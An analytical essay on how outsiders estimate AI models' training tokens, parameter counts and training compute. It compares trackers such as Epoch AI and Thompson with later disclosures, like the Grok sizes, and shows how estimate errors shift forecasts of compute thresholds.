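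OpenAI prepared 499 billion tokens for GPT-3 but stopped training after 300 billion. It also sampled its sources unevenly. According to the GPT-3 paper, training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only 44 percent of the text prepared from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Counting repeated text only once, the model was trained on about 238 billion tokens.

The rule of six uses the 300 billion, but someone studying how much text developers have collected would want one of the other figures. The gap can be large because moderate repetition does little harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models on up to 900 billion tokens and found that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as new data. Further passes helped less and less.

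The dataset size column in Epoch AI's database is meant to count each example once, but it mixes several of these measures. It lists GPT-3 at 370 billion, which matches a worked example in the guide *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* that multiplies the 499 billion prepared tokens by 0.75 words per token. The guide's preferred unit is words because models divide text into tokens differently, and its estimates are meant to be right only to the order of magnitude.

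Many newer entries are in tokens instead of words. Meta trained both Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-70B on 2 trillion tokens, but Epoch lists the smaller model at 1.5 trillion, in words, and the larger at 2 trillion, in tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, 1.5 times the 12 trillion that Databricks used for its model DBRX. Because Epoch lists DBRX in words, at 9 trillion, Alibaba appears to have used twice as much data.

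For Gopher, Epoch lists 300 billion, the number of tokens DeepMind processed in training. The full dataset held 2.35 trillion tokens. For GPT-4, Epoch lists 4.9 trillion, while the leaked account's figure is 13 trillion tokens. These may well be the same estimate, because converting 13 trillion tokens to words and halving the result to account for two passes over the data gives 4.9 trillion.

People who reuse the column can then mislabel it. In a chart that credits Epoch AI, the investment firm BOND gives the unit as tokens and explains that dataset sizes are often measured in total tokens processed. Treating GPT-4's 4.9 trillion as total tokens processed in the rule of six would give a compute estimate 2.7 times too low.

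Trackers sometimes disagree even when they use the same units. Epoch lists 150 trillion training tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Thompson lists 30 trillion. Dividing Epoch's compute figure for the model by six times its active parameters gives about 160 trillion, so Epoch may have calculated its token count from compute. If so, Epoch also converted the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning into tokens, as if it had been used to train the model on more text.

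Even a count of unique tokens depends on how carefully duplicates were removed. *What's in my big data?* reports that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open training dataset, are duplicates.

### Adding up the likely sources

In *What's in My AI?*, Thompson lists the sources a developer probably used, finds the size of each, converts it to tokens and adds up the results. The sizes are usually in bytes, so the estimate depends on the assumed number of bytes per token. The averages Lockwood collects for several datasets range from 3.41 to 4.45 bytes per token.

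The number of tokens per gigabyte varies more between individual sources. By Thompson's figures for the Pile, an open dataset from the research group EleutherAI, a gigabyte of medical grant abstracts contains about 200 million tokens, a gigabyte of computer code 440 million and a gigabyte of mathematics problems 810 million. Someone who used the rate for prose on a dataset that was mostly code would estimate about half the actual number of tokens.

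GPT-3 is a useful example because OpenAI disclosed the number of tokens from each source. It disclosed the size in bytes only for Common Crawl, so Thompson had to infer the sizes of the other sources.

| Source | Tokens (all disclosed) | Size | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 570 GB | Disclosed |
| WebText2, pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 50 GB | Assumed 25 percent larger than GPT-2's dataset |
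| Books1 | 12 billion | 21 GB | Assumed to be Project Gutenberg |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 101 GB | Assumed to be the Bibliotik e-book collection |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 11.4 GB | Taken from the data for an earlier Facebook model |
| Total | 499 billion | 753 GB | |

For most closed models, an outsider has to estimate the number of tokens from dataset sizes. Books2 has a disclosed token count, so this method can be checked against it. At the Pile's bytes-per-token ratio for Bibliotik, 101 gigabytes come to 25 billion tokens, less than half of the 55 billion in Books2. Thompson notes that the ratio for Project Gutenberg, about 1.75 bytes per token, gives a closer match.

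Thompson counts Gutenberg's 3 billion words as 12 billion tokens. That ratio of four tokens per word looks wrong, because the same paper uses 1.3 elsewhere. At 1.3 tokens per word, Gutenberg would have about 3.9 billion tokens, a third of Books1. Neither book collection is a convincing match for OpenAI's.

The books hardly affect the total. Using 25 billion and 3.9 billion tokens for them would lower it by 8 percent, from 499 to 461 billion. Common Crawl has a much larger effect. At four bytes per token, its 570 gigabytes would come to about 143 billion tokens instead of 410 billion, and that error alone would more than halve the total. OpenAI described the data before filtering as compressed, so the 570 gigabytes may be a compressed size too.

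Adding up many sources by hand can also introduce errors. Thompson's total for the Pile is 239 billion tokens in one table and 247 billion in another, mainly because two rows in a later table repeat the values of the rows above them. The error is only 3 percent, and readers can find it because the calculations are public.

The sequel, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Likely Used to Train GPT-5* (Thompson, 2024), is much harder to check. Thompson applied the method a year before OpenAI released the model, and the full derivation is available only to subscribers. Thompson started with OpenAI's known partnerships and listed more than 27 datasets, including Reddit posts, news archives, legal records and YouTube dialogue. They came to around 500 trillion tokens in two petabytes, which filtering would reduce to more than 70 trillion tokens in 281 terabytes.

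The estimate depends heavily on how much data OpenAI filtered out. Cutting 500 trillion tokens to 70 trillion means keeping 14 percent. If OpenAI kept 10 percent, the total would be 50 trillion, and if it kept 25 percent, 125 trillion. Thompson's own page on the model, *GPT 5*, gives about 114 trillion and refers readers to the same paper. A partnership shows only that OpenAI could get the data, and the company may have left some out or repeated the best parts.

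*What's in Grok?* (Thompson, 2025) is a similar analysis of xAI's models, also for subscribers. Thompson writes that xAI had released no comprehensive technical documentation of its datasets, so Thompson had to reconstruct that list too.

### Multiplying size by a ratio

A quicker method is to multiply a model's parameter count by a typical tokens-per-parameter ratio. Thompson uses this as a first check on each token estimate, then adjusts the estimate for what the developer has said about compute, training time, hardware and data.

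The difficulty is choosing the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Thompson (2023) has tracked this ratio since GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a developer with a fixed amount of training compute would get a better model by making it smaller and training it on about 20 tokens per parameter.

Developers soon went well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because they also pay to run a model every time someone uses it. Researchers at MosaicML argued that a company expecting heavy use should train a smaller model for longer. One of their cases compares a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 4.3 trillion tokens with a 41.6-billion-parameter model trained on 7.9 trillion, or 190 tokens per parameter. By the rule of six, the smaller model takes about 10 percent more compute to train, but about 40 percent less to generate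 each token.

Very small models have been trained on far more tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. In April 2026, Liquid AI reached 80,000 per parameter by training LFM2.5-350M, which has 350 million parameters, on 28 trillion tokens.

A guessed ratio also magnifies any error in the model's size. If N is the number of parameters and r is the ratio, the estimated number of tokens is rN. Putting that into the rule of six gives:

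training compute ≈ 6 × N × rN = 6rN²

If someone estimates that a dense model has 200 billion parameters and assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, they get 4 trillion tokens and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model really has 400 billion parameters, the same ratio gives 8 trillion tokens and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling the parameter count quadruples the compute estimate, which puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the true ratio is also 3 times higher than assumed, the true compute is 12 times the first estimate.

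Mixture-of-experts models have two ratios of training tokens to parameters. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 22 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter. Applying Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to the model's 37 billion active parameters would give an estimate of 740 billion tokens, but DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion.

The ratios also keep changing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, so an estimate based on the previous year's typical ratio would be too low by a factor of about three.

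### What open-weight developers report

Recent open-weight models are the best available guide to current practice. The token counts below come from the developers. Tramel (2026) quotes several of them in *synthetic pretraining tracker*, and Willison (2026) reports the one for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
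|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,636 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 31 | 953 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
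| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 46 | 1,098 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 82 | 2,813 |

The token counts differ by a factor of 3, tokens per total parameter by a factor of 7, and tokens per active parameter by a factor of more than 70. The ratio varies even within one company, since DeepSeek used 21 tokens per total parameter for V4-Pro and 82 for its next model.

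It may therefore be better to guess the number of tokens directly. The last five models in the table (all except Qwen3 and the two from 2024) date from 2026, and a guess of 35 trillion tokens would have been within a factor of 1.3 for each. Multiplying total parameters by 20 would have been about right for V4-Pro but four times too low for V4.1-Flash. Using a fixed token count also means that doubling the estimate of a model's size only doubles the estimate of its training compute.

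This shortcut is riskier for closed models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have much more data and compute. Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra would imply 56 trillion training tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, or about 325 trillion at V4-Pro's ratio of 673 tokens per active parameter. OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows which figure is closer to the real one.

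Trackers can differ even on token counts that developers have disclosed. Tramel quotes Meta's figures of about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick, while Epoch lists 30 trillion for both.

### When the total stops meaning much

Token counts are roughly comparable between models trained on web pages and books, but less so now that many developers train on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Trinity Large, an open-weight model from Arcee, was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the dataset. Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 40 percent were synthetic and another 15 percent were rewritten web text.

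Synthetic text can repeat the same information in new words. Hugging Face made the Cosmopedia dataset by asking a model for textbook chapters, blog posts and stories on the same topics for different audiences. For example, it asked for a unit on "Why Go To Space?" for young children, then for high school students, then for professionals. A tracker would count the tokens in all three as unique, though the units may contain many of the same facts. For its Nemotron-3 Nano model, Nvidia got 2.1 trillion new tokens by applying five prompts to web pages it already had.

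Rewriting can still be worthwhile, since a model may learn more from a clear explanation than from the messy page it came from. But once rewritten text is counted, the total amount of data no longer shows how much human writing the developer collected, or how much a model of that size could have learned from it.

Images, audio and video cause a similar problem. Inkling's 45 trillion training tokens include all three, and the number of tokens in a picture depends on how the developer divides it up. About half of Kimi K2.5's tokens came from a second round of training on mixed text and images.

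*Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* points out that reinforcement learning generally has no fixed dataset. Suppose a developer gives a model a 100-token mathematics problem and has it make 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The developer collected 100 tokens, but the model generated and may have trained on 10 million. Adding the 10 million to the pretraining total would overstate the dataset's size, while leaving them out would understate the compute. A tracker could avoid both errors by recording pretraining tokens and reinforcement learning separately.

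### Evidence from tokenizers

Outsiders can sometimes learn what kinds of text a developer used from the model's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Developers commonly build one with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text and merges it into one token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore depends on how common each pair was. If a pair found mainly in computer code was merged early, the sample probably contained a lot of code.

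In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Jonathan Hayase, Alisa Liu and colleagues estimated the proportions of languages and code in the text used to train several tokenizers. They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in texts of each kind, then looked for the mixture that best explained the order in which each tokenizer had merged pairs. They estimated that about 39 percent of the text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60 percent of the text for GPT-3.5's was code.

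These proportions can't give the total size, because doubling the sample without changing the mixture would leave the merges in the same order. Developers also need only a sample of text to build a tokenizer, and they may train the model on a different mixture or reuse an old tokenizer for a new model. The proportions can still improve corpus accounting. Code takes up more tokens per byte than prose, so an outsider who knew a dataset's size in bytes could use them to choose a better rate for converting bytes to tokens.

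### Size bands in public filings

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a European Commission form. The form has three size bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000 and would include both GPT-3 and Llama 2. Every model in the table above would be in the top band, which has no upper limit.

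xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) shows how little a developer has to reveal about size. xAI ticked the top band for text, and also for images (more than 1 billion), audio and video (more than 1 million hours each). It gave no exact totals and didn't say whether its text figure counts repeated passes. The summary confirms that xAI used synthetic data but not how much. xAI also wrote that it keeps refining the model on new data, so any total would soon be out of date.

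The EU summary gives more detail about where the data came from. In late 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. The summary now confirms that the company crawled the web, licensed data, used conversations with Grok and generated text with its own models. Someone estimating how much data Grok 4.5 was trained on by adding up likely sources could use that list, but would still have to guess the size of each source.

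California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post summaries of their training datasets on their websites. The summaries must include the number of data points, but a general range is enough, and the law sets no unit for text. If one developer counts web pages and another counts tokens, their figures for identical datasets could differ by a factor of hundreds.

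## How estimates compared with later disclosures and with one another

The figures in public filings are too coarse to show whether an estimate was right. Checking an estimate requires an exact number from the developer and proof that the estimate came first. Both are available for few closed models. The three clearest cases are all Grok models, two of them because Musk has talked about their size.

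### Three estimates that came first

xAI disclosed that Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. It gave no size for Grok 2 when it released that model in August 2024. Within days, Thompson (2024), in *Grok*, estimated about 600 billion parameters. A year later xAI released the weights, which contain about 270 billion, so the estimate was 2.2 times too high. Someone who had simply assumed that Grok 2 was the same size as Grok-1 would have been off by a factor of only 1.2.

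xAI also kept Grok-3's size to itself at launch in February 2025, as *Grok 3 Scales Up* noted. By April a different Thompson had put a number in a headline: R. Thompson (2025), in *Why Grok 3’s 1.8 Trillion Parameters Are Pointless Without Neuromorphic Chips*. For Grok-4, the tracker's Thompson published an estimate on the day of the launch, 9 July. Thompson (2025), in *xAI Grok 4*, put it at around 5 trillion parameters, based on the workings in earlier papers on GPT-5 and Grok.

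In an interview with the investor Ron Baron on 15 November 2025, quoted by Thompson, Musk said that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion parameters and that "Grok-3 and -4 are based on a 3 trillion parameter model."

| Model | Estimate | Date | Method | Disclosed figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 600 billion (Thompson) | August 2024 | Thompson's general method | 270 billion (released weights) | 2.2 times too high |
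| Grok-3 | 1.8 trillion (R. Thompson) | April 2025 | Number in a headline | 3 trillion (Musk) | 1.7 times too low |
| Grok-4 | 5 trillion (Thompson) | July 2025 | Extrapolation from earlier papers | 3 trillion (Musk) | 1.7 times too high |

Musk presumably meant total parameters and probably rounded. If he rounded to the nearest trillion, the true size is between 2.5 and 3.5 trillion, and the Grok-4 estimate was too high by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Thompson's usual range of plus or minus 50% would have been 2.5 to 7.5 trillion for Grok-4, which includes Musk's figure. For Grok 2, it would have been 300 to 900 billion, which does not include the disclosed size.

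*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a report on Grok-4's launch, listed 1.7 trillion parameters under the model's architecture without marking the number as an estimate. In early 2026, after Musk's statement, *The LLM Parameter Lie* still listed Grok-3 at an estimated 2.7 trillion. That estimate may be consistent with Musk's figure, since 2.7 rounds to 3.

### Thompson's claim of an exact match

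Thompson gives a more flattering account of these estimates, presenting Grok-3 and Grok-4 as the clearest test of the tracker's method. According to Thompson, the tracker estimated 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 in February 2025 and the same for Grok-4 in July, and kept both estimates unchanged until Musk confirmed them.

The Grok-4 part doesn't fit the July newsletter, which gave 5 trillion parameters and called that a centre point. Thompson may have lowered the figure later that month, or the paid table may have differed from the newsletter. By December 2025 the public table listed Grok-4 at 3 trillion, but that was after Musk's interview. The table still gave the newsletter's figure of 80 trillion training tokens, so Thompson seems to have changed only the parameter count. The entry also had a note reading "2.4T?" with a link to a post on X, so Thompson had seen at least one competing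 figure.

The Grok-3 part is harder to check because only subscribers can read the section on model size in Thompson's February 2025 report on Grok. The public abstract gives only a general scale, with the models measured in trillions of parameters. Thompson (2025) covered Grok-3 in a newsletter on 28 February without giving a size.

One public excerpt from the report suggests an estimate below 3 trillion parameters. In it, Thompson wrote that Grok-3 in 4-bit format would fit easily on a single DGX B200, an Nvidia server with eight chips, or on several H100s. At half a byte per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model takes up 1,500 gigabytes, which exceeds the server's 1,440 gigabytes of memory and would require 19 H100s. Either Thompson had a smaller model in mind or the calculation was wrong. A subscriber with a dated copy of the report or the paid table could settle this. Until then, the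 3 trillion figure for Grok-3 doesn't belong in the table above.

Even if both matches are genuine, they count as one success. Musk said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 share a 3-trillion-parameter base, and Thompson's stated reason for giving them the same size was that xAI had described Grok-4 as an upgrade through further training, not a new pretraining run. A correct estimate for Grok-3 therefore made the estimate for Grok-4 correct too. Thompson also rounds large models to whole trillions, which makes a match by chance more likely. For example, a random guess among the whole numbers from 1 to 5 trillion would be right one time in five.

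### Knowledge probes on the Grok models

Li's first set of factual questions, from April 2026, gave estimates of 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok-3, too low by a factor of 1.4, and 3.2 trillion for Grok-4, too high by a factor of 1.07. These estimates came five months after Musk's statement, so they aren't predictions, but Li fitted the line only to open-weight models and did not use Musk's number in the calculation. I think they are mild support for the method.

 

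The two results also differ from each other by a factor of 1.5, even though the models share the same base, so later training can apparently change an estimate by that much without any change in size.

The same effect is larger for Grok 4.20. Gentic.news reports that the model has 500 billion parameters and attributes the figure to Musk. Li's first version estimated the same model at 540 billion when it was allowed to think before answering, which is 1.08 times the reported size, and at 110 billion when it wasn't, which is too low by a factor of 4.5. Removing the hidden floor and the ambiguous questions raises the thinking estimate to 768 billion, or 1.5 times the reported size, with a range from 135 billion to 4.4 trillion.

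The paper generally reported the higher of the two modes, which was the more accurate choice for this model. Musk's figure would also make Grok 4.20 about a sixth the size of Grok-4, so a tracker that assumed each new release was at least as large as the last would have overestimated its size by a factor of about 6.

### Anthropic's statement about training compute

Developers almost never disclose compute for closed models. In December 2026, however, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to 机器之心's report of the post, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. McCandlish later clarified that this includes post-training, according to backslashN.

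People broadened the claim as they repeated it. backslashN attributed it to Kaplan's article on pretraining loss, published at about the same time, and described it as covering Anthropic's frontier models "for the most part". Nesov replied by quoting the post itself, which refers to "Most of the Claude models we released this year", so the largest models could still be above the limit. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable may well be above it, and that Opus 5.5 probably is.

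McCandlish named no models and covered only 2026, so the statement can't show whether Epoch AI's estimates for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, were right. In March 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that another model from that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, in a correction quoted by Willison (2025). The upper end of Epoch's range for that model is also 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch based the range on Anthropic's own comments about cost, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the range is right.

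Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 series is a better case, because he had published it before McCandlish's post. He had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. The rule of six then gives:

6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After the post, he lowered the guesses to 450 billion and 60:

6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If "most" includes the Opus 4 models released in 2026, the earlier guess was at least three times too high. The error could be larger, since McCandlish gave only an upper limit. Nesov chose the new figure to fall below that limit, so the fact that it does is not evidence that it is accurate. The new figure also leaves little room for reinforcement learning. If pretraining used 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all later training would have to fit into the remaining 2.7 × 10²⁵, or about 37 percent as much.

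Nesov had to change several assumptions at once to fit one new fact. He changed the size, the token ratio and the chip utilization, and switched from 8-bit to 16-bit training. Another combination of changes could have fitted just as well. He also cut his guess for Anthropic's next large pretraining run from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although McCandlish had said nothing about that run.

### GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5

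Developers have not disclosed the sizes of most closed models, so the only way to check an estimate is to compare it with another. The results for two OpenAI models are not encouraging.

| Model | Estimate from price and speed, or from the tracker | Li's first version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200 billion (Erdil) | 720 billion | factor of 3.6 |
| o1 | 200 billion (Thompson) | 3.5 trillion | factor of 17.5 |

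For GPT-4o, Erdil allowed for a factor of 2 either way, or 100 to 400 billion parameters, and Li's interval starts at 241 billion, so a true size of 300 billion would fit both estimates. The o1 estimates are too far apart for any size to fit both, since even doubling Thompson's figure gives only 400 billion, a third of the 1.2 trillion at the bottom of Li's interval.

If GPT-4o and o1 share a pretrained model, as their equal losses suggest, they are the same size, and Thompson introduced no error by using Erdil's figure for GPT-4o to check o1. But Li's test puts o1 at 3.5 trillion parameters, 4.9 times its estimate for GPT-4o. Thinking probably accounts for much of this gap, since o1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, and thinking raised the estimate for Grok 4.20 by about the same factor. Li's estimate for o1 is therefore probably too high. That doesn't confirm Erdil's figure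 of 200 billion, because Li's estimate for GPT-4o is still 3.6 times as large without any thinking.

Thompson offers another explanation, that Li's questions measure a model's effective capacity for knowledge rather than its parameter count. If so, a closed model trained on denser data could look larger than it is. Thompson also writes that the results for GPT-4 and o1 are below the widely reported sizes. This is true of GPT-4, which Li puts at 666 billion parameters against a reported 1.76 trillion, but Li's estimate for o1 is far above Thompson's own. The idea of effective capacity may have some merit, but if it can explain away a large gap in either direction, a small gap is only weak evidence that an estimate is right.

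Thompson's figures for GPT-5 differ by as much as the two estimates for o1. The 2024 paper on GPT-5 estimated 5.4 trillion parameters, according to the February 2025 newsletter. The public table later listed 300 billion and then 3 trillion, and its figure for GPT-5.1 changed in the same way. The highest GPT-5 figure is 18 times the lowest, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 4.2 or more. However, Thompson made the 5.4 trillion estimate a year before GPT-5 came out and later suggested that it might describe GPT-4.5 instead.

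### When estimates agree

Thompson also lists four models on which the tracker and Li's first version agree: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Grok-3. The two sources differ by at most a factor of 1.4 on these models. But the same page reproduces Li's results for 30 models, and a size from Thompson is easy to find for 15 of them. The median difference across those 15 is a factor of 2.3, and the four listed models are among the five closest.

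Two of the four agreements are also weaker than they look. For GPT-5, Thompson has 3 trillion and Li has 4.1 trillion, but a few months earlier Thompson's table had 300 billion, about one-fourteenth of Li's figure and well outside Li's interval. If Thompson raised the figure after reading Li's paper, the agreement is not evidence. For Opus 4.6, Thompson has 5 trillion and Li's first version had 5.3 trillion, but removing the floor and the ambiguous questions cut Li's figure to 1.4 trillion. This matters to paying customers because Thompson gives an estimate a higher confidence grade when more independent signals agree on it.

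Signals that look independent can share an input. Thompson estimated GPT-4.5 at 3 to 5.4 trillion parameters using several arguments:

- GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens and GPT-4o cost $10. Multiplying Thompson's 200 billion for GPT-4o by 15 gives 3 trillion.
- OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold. Thompson treated GPT-4's 1.76 trillion parameters as equivalent to a dense model of 352 billion and multiplied by 10, which gives 3.5 trillion.
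- GPT-4.5's benchmark scores resembled those expected of a model with around 3 trillion parameters.
- The GPT-5 paper had arrived at 5.4 trillion for what might be the same model.

The price argument is no more reliable than its estimate of GPT-4o's size. If GPT-4o had 400 billion parameters, which is within Erdil's range, the same multiplication would give 6 trillion, and with Li's 720 billion it would give 10.8 trillion. The efficiency argument starts from the leaked size of GPT-4. Even if that size is correct, the argument is doubtful, because a tenfold gain in efficiency doesn't mean ten times as many parameters.

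Microsoft's MEDEC paper used the tracker's sizes, and Thompson wrote in early 2025 that an Apple paper had used the tracker's analyses too. The 2024 page on Grok describes those analyses as Apple's primary source for model sizes.

It is less clear whether Thompson and Erdil independently estimated GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters. Thompson's table had no size for the model in July 2024. Erdil published the estimate that December, and by February 2025 Thompson was describing 200 billion as a previous estimate, so either could have arrived at the figure first.

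Agreement between two estimates is less informative when both depend on the same facts. If the leak about GPT-4 turned out to be false, Erdil's figure for GPT-4o and Thompson's for GPT-4.5 would both need rechecking, but Li's results would not change. The disagreement between Erdil and Li about GPT-4o is therefore more informative than the agreement between Erdil and Thompson.

### How little three cases can show

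None of the three estimates in the first table was off by more than a factor of 2.2, which sounds reassuring. But suppose that 63 percent of all such estimates were off by more than a factor of 3. Three estimates picked at random would still all be within that factor about 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, three successes rule out only failure rates above 63 percent. That limit is too low, because Grok-3 and Grok-4 share one disclosed size. Counting them as one case raises it to 78 percent.

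Epoch AI's most confident label means that 90 percent of true values should be within a factor of 3 of its estimates. Confirming a rate that high would require 29 disclosures with no misses, or 46 with one, which could take decades at the present pace of disclosure.

The three cases aren't a random sample either, because they all come from one developer. Musk's willingness to discuss Grok's size doesn't show how well anyone has estimated the size of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus. Estimators also choose which results to show. Thompson's worked example covers Grok-3 and Grok-4 but leaves out Grok 2, although xAI had released Grok 2's weights months before Thompson wrote the page.

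Open-weight models provide a much larger sample. In the revised version of Li's test, the estimates for 86 percent of 93 such models were within a factor of 3 of the known size. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate is probably between 78 and 92 percent, though this range is somewhat less certain because many of the models are closely related. The rate was measured only on models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters whose developers publish their weights. For closed models, Li claims only that the method can give a model's order of magnitude and its rank among others.

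Li also describes the method's range as wider than that of estimates based on price and speed. But the method's range comes from measured error, while Erdil's factor of 2 for GPT-4o was a judgement of how rough the calculation was. That judgement can't be tested because OpenAI has never published the model's size.

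## What errors in the estimates do to forecasts

Training compute grows so fast that an error of a factor of 2 or 3 in an estimate shifts a forecast by only months. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute triples in nine months, so a forecast that starts from an estimate three times too high will be about nine months early.

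### From a factor error to a date

Suppose the leading model used C operations and training compute grows g-fold a year. After t years, the leading model uses C × gᵗ, which reaches a threshold T when

t = ln(T ÷ C) ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the estimate of C is k times too high, the forecaster puts kC into the formula instead, and the date comes out too early by

ln k ÷ ln g years

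An estimate that is k times too low makes the forecast date too late by the same amount. The error depends on the growth rate, as the table shows, but not on the threshold, so a forecast for 10²⁷ FLOP is off by as many months as one for 10²⁹. The factors 3, 10 and 31 are the limits of Epoch AI's three confidence labels.

| Factor error | Shift at 4.3-fold growth | Shift at 3-fold growth | Shift at 2.5-fold growth |
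|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 years | 0.63 years | 0.76 years |
| 3 | 0.75 years | 1.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 31 | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |

Epoch's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 4.3-fold annual growth from the model's release in September 2026, the leading model would reach 10²⁸ FLOP around April 2028. If the estimate is three times too low, the date would be July 2027, and if it is three times too high, January 2029. If the estimate were labelled Speculative, the date could be off by up to 2.4 years either way, a range of almost five years.

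The benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is about a quarter of the middle of the range calculated from its chips and training time. A forecaster who switched from one to the other would move every date by almost a year.

### Scatter and drift

Most forecasts use a line fitted to many models. If the errors in the estimates are independent, high estimates partly cancel out low ones, and the line's error shrinks with the square root of the number of models. With 25 models whose estimates are typically off by a factor of 3, the middle of the line is typically off by a factor of 3^(1/5), or about 1.25, which shifts a forecast date by about two months. The ends of the line are roughly twice as uncertain, so a forecast that starts from the newest models might be off by three or four months.

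In practice, the errors cancel less than this because some are shared. Epoch AI based its Grok-4 estimate on Grok-3 and its estimates for the first Claude 4 models on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twenty-five estimates linked this way contain less information than 25 independent ones.

Drift, a change in the average error over time, is more harmful because adding more models does nothing to reduce it. Suppose a tracker's estimates start out correct, but three years later they are typically three times too high. The growing error multiplies each year's apparent growth by the cube root of 3, or 1.44:

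3.0 × 3^(1/3) ≈ 4.3

If the estimates drift too high over time, they can make true growth of 3.0-fold a year look like 4.3-fold. If they drifted too low by the same amount, true growth of 6.2-fold would also look like 4.3-fold. In neither case would the average error exceed the range of Epoch's most confident label.

A forecaster who trusted the drifting estimates would be wrong about both the starting point and the growth rate. At 4.3-fold growth a year, compute rises a hundredfold in 3.2 years. But if the latest estimates are three times too high, compute has to rise 300-fold to reach the same threshold. At 3.0-fold growth a year, that takes 5.2 years, so the forecast would be two years early.

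Errors in the estimates may well drift over time because trackers have had to replace disclosed figures with indirect evidence. Benchmark-based estimates tend to become too high as training methods improve, while estimates that count only pretraining become too low as reinforcement learning grows. Nobody outside the companies has enough recent disclosures to tell which effect is larger.

A recent drift in the estimates changes the measured long-run growth rate fairly little. If models were spread evenly over the 16 years since 2010, an overestimate that grew to a factor of 3 over the last three years would make true growth of 4.2-fold a year look like 4.3-fold. A forecaster who fitted only those three years, perhaps to check whether growth had changed, would get the full effect of the drift.

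### Records and counts

Random errors in the estimates cancel out only when a forecast depends on an average. Dror Poleg's *Frontier training compute* instead charts the highest compute estimate to date, so the errors don't cancel there. The chart uses Epoch AI's database, and Poleg warns that recent estimates can be revised.

If five models each used 10²⁶ FLOP and one of the five estimates is three times too high, the chart's record will be 3 × 10²⁶. The other four estimates don't lower the record, even if they are too low. It stays too high until another model passes it, which takes about nine months at 4.3-fold annual growth.

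Scatter in the estimates also inflates forecasts of how many models will exceed a legal threshold for compute. There are usually more models just below a high threshold than just above it, so errors wrongly place more models above it than below it. Suppose 40 models used between a third of the threshold and the full amount, and 10 used between one and three times the threshold. In each group, a fifth of the estimates are three times too high and another fifth are three times too low. Eight of the smaller models then appear to be above the threshold and two of the larger ones below it, so the count rises from 10 to 16 even though overestimates and underestimates are equally common and equally large.

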